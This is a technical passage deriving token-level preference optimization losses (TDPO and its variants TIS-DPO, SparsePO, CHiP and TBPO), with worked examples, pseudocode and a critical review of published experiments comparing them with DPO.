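With states and token rewards as before, let Q_ref(s, a) be the expected total reward if token a is added to s and the reference model writes the rest. Let V_ref(s) be the average of Q_ref(s, a) over next tokens a drawn from the reference model. The advantage is then A_ref(s, a) = Q_ref(s, a) − V_ref(s). None of these quantities contains a KL penalty, because the reference model's KL divergence from itself is zero.

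At each prefix, TDPO looks for the next-token distribution that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\,A_{\text{ref}}(s,z)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\bigr).$$

The form comes from trust region policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each step raises the advantage measured under the old policy while limiting the KL distance from that policy. Zeng and colleagues prove that if a new policy has an average A_ref of at least zero at every state, its expected reward is at least as high as the reference model's. The maximizer meets this condition because copying the reference model scores zero, so the maximizer must score at least zero.

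The solution has the familiar exponential form:

$$\pi^*(z\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\,e^{\,Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z)/\beta}.$$

Solving it for Q_ref gives

$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

The partition function is a bigger obstacle in TDPO than in DPO, where the single Z for each prompt cancels. TDPO has one Z per prefix, and the chosen and rejected responses have different prefixes after the first token where they differ. Subtracting one response's Q-values from the other's therefore leaves intractable partition functions.

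### A preference as a difference of summed advantages

Zeng and colleagues get round this by rewriting the Bradley–Terry model in terms of advantages. Adding a token leads to exactly one next state, so for any policy π the advantage of the token at position t is r(s_t, y^t) + V_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t). Summed along a complete response, the intermediate values cancel as they did for DPO:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_\pi(s_t,y^t)=r(x,y)-V_\pi(s_1).$$

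V_π(s_1) drops out of the comparison, so the probability that a judge prefers y_w is

$$\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t A_\pi(s_t^w,y_w^t)-\sum_t A_\pi(s_t^l,y_l^t)\Bigr).$$

The proof works for any policy π, including the reference model, an optimal policy and one that picks tokens at random, so the equality adds no assumption about how people judge. The paper nonetheless presents it as an equivalence between the Bradley–Terry model and the regret preference model, in which a person's judgment depends on advantages instead of rewards. The equality is the potential-based shaping of the previous section, with V_π as the potential, and it has the same limits.

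The New Mexico example shows the choice TDPO makes within this family. Under the reference model, the expected reward is 0.5 at the bare prompt, 1 after "Santa" and 0 after "Los". The advantages are therefore 0.5 for "Santa", 1 for "Fe", −1 for "Rosa", −0.5 for "Los" and 0 for "Alamos". They sum to 1.5 for "Santa Fe" and −0.5 for each of the other answers, so the gap is 2, as in every other split. The choice of baseline leaves the preferences unchanged but determines which KL term appears in the loss.

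### Why the term is a forward KL

With the reference model as the baseline, the advantage is Q_ref for the token in question minus the average of Q_ref over the reference model's tokens. The term β log Z(s) is the same for every token at that position, so it appears in both parts and cancels within the position, without any help from the other response. What remains is

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}-\beta\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}.$$

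The sum on the right averages over the reference model, so it equals minus the forward KL. Subtracting it adds a forward KL:

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\bigr).$$

TDPO's objective penalizes reverse KL, but the resulting loss contains forward KL. The forward KL term exactly cancels the negative average of the implicit token rewards over tokens sampled from the reference model, so TDPO's token score averages zero over those tokens at every position.

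Write ℓ(y) for the summed token log-ratios of a response and K(y) for its sequential forward KL. Putting the trainable policy in place of π* gives the first version of the loss, TDPO1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{1}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\bigr]-\beta\bigl[K(y_l)-K(y_w)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The TDPO1 loss contains only the difference between the forward KLs on the two responses, so it would not change if the policy moved away from the reference model by the same amount on both. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless call the forward KL a constraint.

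The second version, TDPO2, is the one they recommend:

$$\mathcal{L}_{2}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\bigr]-\alpha\beta\bigl[K(y_l)-\mathrm{sg}\,K(y_w)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here α scales the KL difference, and the stop-gradient operator sg keeps the value of K(y_w) but treats it as a constant when computing updates. The paper's defaults are α = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

For the Canberra pair, if the probabilities of all tokens outside the earlier table change by one common factor at each position, the sequential forward KL is 0.118 for the chosen response and 0.176 for the rejected one. The first position, where "Canberra" and "Sydney" compete, adds 0.100 to both totals because the two responses have the same prefix there, so it contributes nothing to the difference. The correction lowers the input to σ from 0.148 under DPO to 0.142 under TDPO1 and 0.145 under TDPO2.

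### The computation and its cost

All three losses need only a few lines, here in a condensed form:

```
for each response y in {w, l}:
    P = log_softmax(policy logits)       # positions × vocabulary
    R = log_softmax(reference logits)    # same shape, no gradient
    ell[y] = sum over t of ( P[t, y_t] - R[t, y_t] )
    K[y]   = sum over t, v of exp(R[t, v]) * ( R[t, v] - P[t, v] )

DPO:    m = beta * ( ell[w] - ell[l] )
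TDPO1:  m = beta * ( ell[w] - ell[l] - ( K[l] - K[w] ) )
TDPO2:  m = beta * ( ell[w] - ell[l] - alpha * ( K[l] - stop_gradient(K[w]) ) )

loss = -log sigmoid(m)
```

Logits are the raw scores a network gives to every token in the vocabulary before softmax turns them into probabilities. The KL line uses all the logits from both models to compute an exact sum, without sampling.

This adds little computation for the policy, because training already produces its logits. For the reference model, a DPO run can compute the log-probabilities once, store one number per token and then unload the model. A pair of 500-token responses takes 1,000 numbers. But TDPO needs the reference model's full distribution at every position, which for a vocabulary of 50,000 comes to 50 million numbers per pair, or 200 megabytes at four bytes each. A batch of 64 pairs, the size that Zeng and colleagues used, would take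 12.8 gigabytes for the reference distributions alone. The practical alternative is to keep the reference model in memory and run it again on every batch.

### What each loss does to the logits

Zeng and colleagues explain the stop-gradient by looking at the direction in which each term moves the policy. The derivatives are simple enough to write out. Take one position, and let a be the token in the data. Raising log π(a) moves the logits in the direction e_a − π, where e_a is 1 for token a and 0 elsewhere. Raising the forward KL moves them in the direction π − π_ref. In TDPO1, the chosen response contributes both, and the policy's own probabilities cancel:

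$$(e_a-\pi)+(\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}})=e_a-\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

The three-token example makes the difference visible. The reference model gives the tokens probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the policy has almost deleted the third, with (0.7, 0.299, 0.001). If the data contain the first token here, each loss pushes on the logits as follows, up to the common factor βσ(−m):

| Response and loss | First token (in the data) | Second token | Third token |
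|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, DPO and TDPO2 | +0.300 | −0.299 | −0.001 |
| Chosen, TDPO1 | +0.500 | −0.300 | −0.200 |
| Rejected, DPO | −0.300 | +0.299 | +0.001 |
| Rejected, TDPO1 | −0.500 | +0.300 | +0.200 |
| Rejected, TDPO2 with α = 0.5 | −0.400 | +0.300 | +0.100 |

In a chosen response, DPO's push on a token fades as the policy becomes sure of it. TDPO1's push on the chosen token is 1 − π_ref(a), however probable the policy has already made it. TDPO1 also still pushes the third token down with a strength of 0.2 when its probability is already 0.001. So TDPO1 lowers its loss by increasing the forward KL along the chosen response, which is the reverse of what a constraint should do. Zeng and colleagues describe this effect as speeding up training but making it less stable, and they removed it by blocking the gradient of that KL term.

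In a rejected response, the KL term pulls the policy toward the reference model. When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected token, it redistributes that probability to the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities under the policy, so a token near zero stays near zero. TDPO2 redistributes a share α of it in proportion to the reference model's probabilities instead, which makes the push on the third token a hundred times larger than under DPO.

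The KL term protects the rejected token itself much less. Its logit moves by −1 + (1 − α)π(a) + απ_ref(a), which is never positive when α is 1 or less. With α = 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5, the KL term reduces the downward push on a nearly deleted token from 1 to 0.75, and the token's probability keeps falling until the factor σ(−m) becomes small. The push reverses only when απ_ref(a) exceeds 1. With α = 2 and a reference probability of 0.6, the token would settle at a probability of 0.2. This may partly explain why Zeng and colleagues found the reward hard to optimize at larger values of α, though any stronger penalty would also slow training.

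The KL values also affect the update through the factor σ(−m), which scales the gradient for the whole pair. When the policy has diverged further on the rejected response than on the chosen one, m falls and the update grows. Zeng and colleagues saw this imbalance develop under DPO on movie reviews and designed the method to correct it. However, K(y_w) still increases m even though its gradient is blocked, so a policy that has drifted far along the chosen response gets a smaller update on that pair, including a smaller correction along the rejected response.

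The stop-gradient has a further consequence that the paper doesn't discuss: TDPO2 no longer leads to the policy that the derivation started from. Suppose judges prefer response a to response b with frequency p, and the policy's loss already predicts p. Under DPO or TDPO1, the updates from pairs labeled in favor of a cancel those from pairs labeled in favor of b. Under TDPO2 with α = 1, where the predicted preference is still the one the theory gives, they leave a remainder. The gradient of the expected loss is then

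$$\alpha\beta\,p(1-p)\,\nabla\bigl[K(a)+K(b)\bigr],$$

so training continues to reduce the forward KL on both responses. The pull is strongest where judges split evenly, at 0.25αβ, and drops to 0.09αβ where they agree nine times in ten. The same remainder appears at other values of α, although the prediction itself then also differs from the theory's. Blocking the gradient has thus turned a piece of bookkeeping into a real penalty. TDPO1 is faithful to the derivation and encourages divergence on chosen responses, while TDPO2 restrains divergence because it departs from the derivation.

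### One step of improvement

Even TDPO1 does not lead to DPO's optimum, because it defines its Q-values as if the reference model will finish the response, when the improved policy will.

The gap appears even when a response has only two binary tokens. In this example, the reference model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at each position, β is 1, and the reward is 1 for the response (1, 1) and 0 for the other three. DPO's optimum makes (1, 1) e times as likely as each of the others, so its probability is e/(e + 3) ≈ 0.475.

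Computing TDPO's optimum takes two steps. After a first 1, the second token's Q-values are 1 and 0, so the policy chooses 1 with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. At the first position, 1 has a Q-value of 0.5 because the reference model would follow it with another 1 half the time, so the policy chooses it with probability e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.622. The probability of generating two 1s is the product, 0.455. DPO's first step uses the value 0.620 instead of 0.5, which accounts for a better choice of second token than the reference model's, and gives the first 1 a probability of 0.650.

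The KL term makes up exactly this difference. For each response under TDPO's optimum, the log-ratio and the forward KL add up to the reward minus V_ref at the bare prompt, which is 0.25:

| Response | Summed log-ratio | Sequential forward KL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.599 | 0.151 | 0.750 |
| (1, 0) | −0.401 | 0.151 | −0.250 |
| (0, 1) | −0.281 | 0.031 | −0.250 |
| (0, 0) | −0.281 | 0.031 | −0.250 |

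TDPO1 fits the preference data perfectly at this policy, while DPO fits the same data perfectly at a different policy.

The gap is tiny in this example, where TDPO's policy scores 0.356 on the original objective of reward minus KL and DPO's scores 0.357. With a small β the gap can be large. Suppose that the opening token A always leads to a reward of 0.6, while B leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability under the reference model, for an average of 0.5. At β = 0.1, TDPO's optimum opens with A 73% of the time, even though it would almost always pick the good continuation after B. DPO's optimum opens with B 96% of the time. The expected reward is 0.71 for TDPO's optimum and 0.99 for DPO's.

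Repeating the procedure with the new policy as the reference would correct the choice, because B would then be worth almost 1. A single run of TDPO is one step of policy improvement, so β does not have quite the same meaning in the two methods. It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, since one pair per prompt leaves any of these losses far from its theoretical optimum.

### The policy's own baseline

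The telescoping sum allows any policy as the baseline, and another choice reverses the sign of the KL term. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, build a method that multiplies each token's terms by an estimated weight. With every weight set to 1, their derivation follows TDPO's except that Q and V belong to the policy under training. The baseline is then an average over the policy's tokens, and the average log-ratio under the policy is plus the reverse KL. Subtracting it gives

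$$A_{\pi^*}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\bigr).$$

In the three-token example with the policy at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the first token's log-ratio is 0.336. With every score divided by β, TDPO1 raises it to 0.336 + 0.092 = 0.428, and TIS-DPO lowers it to 0.336 − 0.085 = 0.251. TDPO1's KL terms lower the loss when the policy diverges from the reference model on the chosen response and stays close to it on the rejected one, while TIS-DPO's KL terms lower the loss in the reverse case.

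The two-token example shows how the choice of baseline moves the optimum:

| Baseline | KL term added to the log-ratio | Value after a first 1 | Probability of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's value (TDPO1) | plus forward KL | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| Best value net of KL penalties (DPO) | none | 0.620 | 0.475 |
| Policy's own value (TIS-DPO, weights of 1) | minus reverse KL | 0.731 | 0.493 |

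TDPO1 undervalues the first 1 because it leaves out the improvement in the second token. TIS-DPO overvalues it because it includes the improved second token but not the KL penalty of 0.111 for that improvement. DPO includes both, which gives 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620.

TIS-DPO's derivation is weaker than TDPO's. The average advantage of any policy over its own tokens is zero by definition, so an objective made of that average minus a KL penalty is largest when the policy copies the reference model, which leaves nothing to learn. The exponential solution follows only if Q is held fixed while solving for the policy, and Q and the policy are then required to agree. The appendix also switches the direction of the KL from one line to the next, writing an average over the policy as if it were a forward KL. The reverse KL in the main text is correct. Liu and colleagues describe TIS-DPO as TDPO with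 a weight on each token, which is accurate for the log-ratios but not for the KL term.

*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) arrives at the same expression through an error in its derivation. The method multiplies each token's log-ratio and KL by learned masks between 0 and 1. It takes the baseline under the reference model, as TDPO does, and the first steps are correct. The appendix then mistakenly replaces the negative of the reference model's average of log(π*/π_ref), which equals the forward KL, with the negative reverse KL. This changes both the direction and the sign, and the wrong term carries through to the loss in the main text.

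Christopoulou and colleagues state that SparsePO becomes equivalent to TDPO when every mask equals 1, but their equations reduce to TIS-DPO with weights of 1. It isn't clear from the formulas which KL term the experiments used, and an implementation built on TDPO's code could have the right one. If the code follows the formulas, any comparison they report between SparsePO and TDPO tests a different KL term as well as the masks.

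### The KL term in models that read images

A sign problem of a different kind occurs in multimodal training, where the model answers questions about pictures. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, wanted to reduce hallucinations, meaning descriptions of things that are not in the image. Their loss adds four parts:

- ordinary DPO on whole responses
- a version of DPO with extra weight on the segments that differ between the two responses
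- a comparison between the original image and a noisy copy of it
- a token-level term borrowed from TDPO2, with a weight of 0.1.

The token-level term is

$$\mathrm{sg}\bigl(\beta K(y_w)\bigr)-\beta K(y_l).$$

TDPO2 has the same expression inside σ, where training increases it and so reduces K(y_l). CHiP adds it directly to the loss, which training decreases. Taken literally, CHiP's formula makes the policy diverge further from the reference model on rejected responses, the opposite of TDPO2's effect. Because the expression is outside σ, the coefficient on K(y_l), 0.05 at the paper's β of 0.5, never shrinks. K(y_l) also has no upper limit, so this part of the loss can fall indefinitely.

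The released code may well use the other sign, and the reported results don't settle the matter. In a test on 300 image descriptions, Fu and colleagues found hallucinations in 4.9% of answers with the term and 6.1% without it, a difference of three or four answers. Chance, or a term with the wrong sign and a small weight, could easily produce that difference.

### A preference at every token

All the losses so far add up the tokens first and then apply one σ to the totals. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that such methods only redistribute a judgment of the whole response, and never state which token should win at a given prefix. Their alternative, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), keeps TDPO's objective and its optimum but changes the preference model. At each step t it compares the winner's token with the loser's:

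$$p_t=\sigma\bigl(S(s_t^w,y_w^t)-S(s_t^l,y_l^t)\bigr).$$

The score S is Q_ref in the TBPO-Q variant and A_ref in TBPO-A. Individual tokens have no labels of their own, so each step takes the label of the whole response.

Substituting TDPO's formula for A_ref gives the relation that TBPO-A trains the policy to satisfy. With k for the forward KL at a single position, it is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w^t\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t\mid s_t^w)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l^t\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t\mid s_t^l)}=\frac1\beta\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}+k(s_t^l)-k(s_t^w).$$

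This is TDPO1's expression for one position. In TBPO-Q, log Z(s_l) − log Z(s_w) replaces the KL difference, because Q_ref still contains the partition function. In both variants, the correction depends only on the prefixes. It is needed because the two tokens follow different prefixes, one of which may already be better.

In the two-token example, a second 1 has a Q-value of 1 after a first 1 and 0 after a first 0. These Q-values alone give odds of e, or 2.718, in favor of the 1 that follows a 1. TDPO's optimal policy gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.731 and 0.5, a ratio of only 1.462. The correction divides the odds by the ratio of the partition functions, 1.859 and 1, so 2.718/1.859 = 1.462. The prefix accounts for the remaining factor of 1.859.

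TBPO trains the policy to match this ratio of probabilities and measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. Different convex functions give different losses, including the logistic loss used in DPO. Computing Z(s) requires a sum over the vocabulary that depends on unknown Q-values, so Nguyen and colleagues attach a small network to the language model's last layer to predict log Z(s), and block its gradients from reaching the language model.

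Their objection to TDPO is partly right. If preferences were available for every pair of responses, TDPO1 would determine each token's score exactly. The scores average zero under the reference model at every position, so averaging the total score over the reference model's continuations of a prefix gives the sum of the scores in that prefix. Subtracting the sums for successive prefixes then gives each token's score. With only one pair per prompt, these averages can't be computed, and the division of the total score among tokens is as undetermined as it is in DPO.

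TBPO assumes that the label at each step follows its token-level model, and the paper proves that its objective recovers TDPO's optimal policy under this assumption. In the Canberra pair, "is" is an equally ordinary next token after "Canberra" and "Sydney". Its advantage is about zero in both responses, so under TBPO-A's model each "is" should win about half the time. But the training label always marks the chosen response's "is" as the winner, because the judge was reacting to the city. TBPO-Q handles this case better because Q_ref after "Canberra is" still reflects the value of the correct start.

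Matching tokens by position creates a second problem. If the chosen response began "It is Canberra", the second comparison would be between "is" and "is", and the third between "Canberra" and "the". The correction for prefixes keeps such comparisons mathematically valid, but they carry little information about which word the judge preferred.

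## What per-token KL terms do to divergence, diversity and quality

TDPO2 contains a KL penalty that plain DPO lacks, so it should keep the policy closer to the reference model, at least on rejected responses. Zeng and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and reported less divergence, more diversity and better answers than DPO. Three other groups have since trained both TDPO and DPO, two in 2024 and one in 2026, and found much smaller differences.

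### Divergence on movie reviews

The first test used IMDb film reviews. The policy had to continue a review from its opening words in a positive tone, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The starting model was GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters), already fine-tuned on reviews. Zeng and colleagues trained DPO at β = 0.1 and tracked the sequential KL separately on chosen and rejected responses. Under DPO, the KL grew much faster on rejected responses, and the gap kept widening. The gap was smallest under TDPO2, and TDPO1 fell between TDPO2 and DPO.

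The gradients in the previous section help explain the imbalance. DPO's push on a chosen token fades as the token becomes probable, but its push on a rejected token grows as the token becomes improbable, until the factor σ(−m) slows it.

A policy can usually gain reward by moving further from the reference model, so Zeng and colleagues compared the methods by their reward–KL frontiers, the highest reward each method reaches at a given level of divergence. They scored the models every 100 training steps. TDPO2 had the best frontier, followed by TDPO1 and then DPO. Values of α from 1 to 5 controlled the KL more tightly but made the reward harder to raise, so they used α = 0.5 for the rest of the paper.

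However, they ran DPO only at β = 0.1, while they ran TDPO2 at several values of α. Changing β is the normal way to trade reward against divergence in DPO, so these checkpoints cover only part of DPO's frontier.

Christopoulou and colleagues repeated the experiment later in 2024 with the same starting model and classifier. They trained each method at 17 values of β between 0.01 and 20, and every 100 steps they sampled one continuation for each test prompt. TDPO1 reached higher rewards than DPO, but with a larger divergence. TDPO2 diverged slightly more than TDPO1 and reached no higher reward. The sweep of β therefore reproduced TDPO1's lead over DPO but not TDPO2's lead over TDPO1.

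The two groups also measured KL on different text. The 2024 curves for chosen and rejected responses were measured on text from the dataset, while Christopoulou and colleagues averaged over text the policy had written. An invented example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a review can continue with praise or a complaint. The reference model chooses each half the time and the trained policy chooses praise 99% of the time, so the reverse KL for that choice is 0.64. If the rest of the response adds 0.5 after praise and 2.0 after a complaint, the KL totals 2.64 along a complaint in the dataset but averages about 1.15 over the policy's own text.

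| Text on which KL is measured | Before a penalty | After the penalty cuts 2.0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response (praise) | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Rejected response (complaint) | 2.64 | 1.14 |
| The policy's own samples, on average | 1.15 | 1.14 |

The penalty completely closes the gap between chosen and rejected responses, but the KL of the policy's own output hardly changes because the policy almost never writes a complaint. Similarly, TDPO2's KL gradient acts only along rejected responses, the kind of text training teaches the policy to avoid. The curves that Zeng and colleagues plotted could therefore improve a lot while the policy's actual output stays about as far from the reference model as before.

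This argument doesn't explain why TDPO2 diverged slightly more than TDPO1, since the gradients predict the opposite order. The settings differed too. Christopoulou and colleagues used α = 0.7, which they took to be the best value Zeng and colleagues found for IMDb. Zeng and colleagues also don't specify whether they computed KL for the frontier, as opposed to the curves, on generated or existing text.

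### Diversity and the entropy result

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses in the Anthropic dialogues, then used the result as the reference model and the starting point for training with four different losses. One was the forward-KL version of DPO that Wang and colleagues had derived for whole responses. Zeng and colleagues measured diversity by predictive entropy.

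| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

TDPO2 leads on both measures. This would be a remarkable result, because forward KL had previously bought diversity at the cost of accuracy.

The DPO baseline in this table looks weak, though. On the same model and dataset, Wang and colleagues got almost the same accuracy for forward KL, but their DPO reached 67.19%, nearly eight points above the DPO result here and almost equal to TDPO2's. The two groups may have used different values of β or computed accuracy differently (Zeng and colleagues describe it only as the accuracy of generated responses relative to the chosen ones). Still, the gap between the two DPO results is about as large as the gain Zeng and colleagues report for TDPO2, so a poorly tuned baseline could account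 for most of the improvement.

The entropy gain is also hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues don't report the reference model's entropy, so it is unclear whether TDPO2 kept diversity that DPO had destroyed or spread its probability more widely than the reference model did. TDPO1 gained almost as much entropy as TDPO2, although its loss encourages divergence on chosen responses, so it is difficult to credit the gain to the KL constraint.

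Entropy can also rise without any improvement in the text. In the three-token example from the first section, training lowered the entropy from 1.03 to 0.80. Suppose that the trained policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) now picks a token uniformly at random half the time. Its probabilities become (0.517, 0.267, 0.217), and its entropy rises to 1.03, the same as the reference model's, so by this measure the policy has regained all its diversity. To distinguish useful diversity from random noise, researchers have to measure quality on the same samples they use to measure diversity.

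Christopoulou and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J with DPO, TDPO1, TDPO2 and their own methods, using β = 0.5 for DPO and TDPO. For each of 120 posts, they sampled five summaries at each of four temperatures (lower temperatures concentrate sampling on the most probable tokens). They compared self-BLEU with two measures of relevance, ROUGE-L, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. They also used a measure that combined diversity with faithfulness to the post. The gaps between methods narrowed as the temperature rose, and at a temperature of 1 all the models performed comparably on every measure. At least on this task, neither version of TDPO kept an advantage over DPO in diversity as the temperature rose.

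More recently, Nguyen and colleagues claimed that TBPO, their method with a preference at every token, produces more varied output than other token-level methods and DPO. If that holds, a KL penalty on rejected responses may not be the best way to preserve variety.

### Answer quality in small models

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge to test whether the extra control produced better answers. On prompts from the Anthropic test set, DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 each won at least half of their comparisons with the chosen responses at a sampling temperature of 0.75. They then used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight fields including writing and mathematics, to compare these models with the fine-tuned starting model and a model trained with PPO against a public reward model. TDPO2 had the highest win rate. With 80 questions, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 5.6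 points, so only a large lead would be convincing.

Christopoulou and colleagues tested general abilities and programming, where scoring does not depend on a model's judgment. For general abilities, they trained Pythia-1.4B on the Anthropic data, with β = 0.1 for DPO and both versions of TDPO and α = 0.5. They averaged the scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard 2, a public collection of tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. For programming, they sampled 100 solutions per problem from StarCoder-1B, a code model, on MBPP, a set of Python exercises. This produced 183 training problems with at least two solutions that passed the tests and one that failed. They trained on pairs of passing and failing programs and evaluated the models on held-out MBPP problems and HumanEval, another programming benchmark. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct.

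| Test | Before preference training | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard average | 7.22 | 5.74 | 5.71 | 5.32 |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 12.22 | 14.61 | 14.46 | 13.30 |
| HumanEval pass@10 | 24.69 | 28.42 | 27.42 | 26.06 |
| HumanEval pass@100 | 38.41 | 46.34 | 46.34 | 45.73 |
| MBPP pass@1 | 17.83 | 21.36 | 21.58 | 19.93 |
| MBPP pass@10 | 39.94 | 44.71 | 44.48 | 42.51 |
| MBPP pass@100 | 59.60 | 62.40 | 61.60 | 62.00 |

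Every preference training method lowered the average leaderboard score. TDPO2 lowered it by 1.90 points and DPO by 1.48, although a loss that kept the policy closer to the reference model, which is also the starting model, might be expected to preserve more of its abilities.

All of TDPO2's shortfall against DPO comes from IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. The average counts IFEval twice, once by instruction and once by prompt. The percentages by prompt correspond to the starting model following every instruction in 81 of 541 prompts, DPO in 57, TDPO1 in 54 and TDPO2 in 45. The 12-prompt difference between DPO and TDPO2 is only slightly larger than its standard error, about 10 if the two counts are independent. On the other five tests TDPO2 had the higher average, 2.09 against 1.64 for DPO, but the scale runs to 100 and all the models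 scored close to chance. The leaderboard results don't support TDPO, but they are too noisy to show that TDPO2 does harm.

The programming results are more informative because Christopoulou and colleagues tuned β separately for each method, over eight values from 0.1 to 10. They chose the value by pass@10 on HumanEval itself, which could inflate every method's score there, so the 500 MBPP test problems are the cleaner comparison. On MBPP, TDPO1 is level with DPO, while TDPO2 improved pass@1 over the starting model by 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 for DPO. On HumanEval, TDPO2 gained 1.1 points and DPO gained 2.4. We would expect these smaller gains for TDPO2 if its penalty mostly slows changes to the policy.

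Pass@100 is also a rough test of useful diversity, since a model that tries many different approaches should solve more problems in 100 attempts. TDPO2 closes most of the gap with DPO at k = 100 but doesn't overtake it. On HumanEval, DPO and TDPO1 each solved 76 of the 164 problems, and TDPO2 solved 75.

Christopoulou and colleagues conclude from these experiments that limiting divergence keeps a model within its original domain but does not guarantee a higher reward or better task performance. They think plain KL control can even get in the way when the preference is complex, as with helpfulness or code that must run. They were proposing a competing method, so they had no incentive to make TDPO look good. But DPO also beat their own method on HumanEval, which suggests that they took care with the baselines.

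### Seven-billion-parameter models

Liu and colleagues compared DPO and TDPO in their experiments on TIS-DPO, the weighted method described in the previous section. They trained LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B for one epoch at β = 0.1 on the Anthropic data and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. They then sent the models requests designed to elicit harmful answers and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. They also used GPT-4 to compare each method's answers with DPO's.

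| Model and training data | Safe answers, DPO | Safe answers, TDPO | TDPO's win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.4% | 75.9% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B, Anthropic | 56.7% | 55.9% | 51.1% |
| Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.2% | 82.3% | 51.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Anthropic | 63.3% | 64.8% | 53.2% |

TDPO is within 1.5 points of DPO in every row. If the test contained 500 requests, the standard error of each percentage would be about two points, so none of these differences means much alone. For Mistral, however, they all favor TDPO. Its harmfulness and helpfulness scores were also slightly better on both datasets, and its MT-Bench score was equal or 0.1 higher.

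The LLaMA2 rows need more caution because TDPO and the prompt-based version of TIS-DPO have identical safety, harmfulness, helpfulness and MT-Bench scores on both datasets. Only their win rates differ. Two different losses are very unlikely to match on eight scores, so a copying error seems the most probable cause. The Mistral rows show no such overlap.

Liu and colleagues also removed the KL term from the DPO-based version of TIS-DPO, which uses two additional DPO models to estimate a weight for each token. For LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, this lowered the share of safe answers from 96.7% to 95.3% and helpfulness from 8.0 to 7.9, raised the harmfulness score from 0.1 to 0.4, and left MT-Bench at 4.3. They conclude that the term speeds up training slightly without affecting the final result, and compare it with the KL difference in TDPO1.

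A second variant of TIS-DPO sets every token weight to 1, which leaves DPO plus the KL term. The share of safe answers fell to 74.9%, almost the same as the 74.4% for plain DPO, so here too the KL term made very little difference. As the previous section showed, TIS-DPO subtracts a reverse KL from each token's score, while TDPO1 adds a forward KL. If the LLaMA2 row for TDPO is correct, both methods came within 1.5 points of plain DPO despite the opposite signs of their KL terms, so the details of the derivation seem to matter very little for the result with this model and dataset.

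The most recent comparison is by Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, proposes leaving very common tokens out of the DPO sum and includes TDPO as a baseline. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the model wrote five responses, and a reward model picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. They tried β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for both methods, and the best settings were β = 0.01 for DPO and β = 0.1 with α = 0.5 for TDPO.

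| Test | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, TDPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score from a reward model | 1.231 ± 0.045 | 1.220 ± 0.051 | 2.15 ± 0.058 | 2.14 ± 0.057 |
| MT-Bench | 8.43 ± 0.060 | 8.475 ± 0.055 | 7.66 ± 0.067 | 7.85 ± 0.061 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 49.72 ± 0.65 | 49.90 ± 0.71 | 50.43 ± 0.72 | 50.00 ± 0.71 |
| Arena-Hard, length-controlled (%) | 52.1 ± 0.65 | 53.0 ± 0.55 | 34.9 ± 0.68 | 35.0 ± 0.66 |

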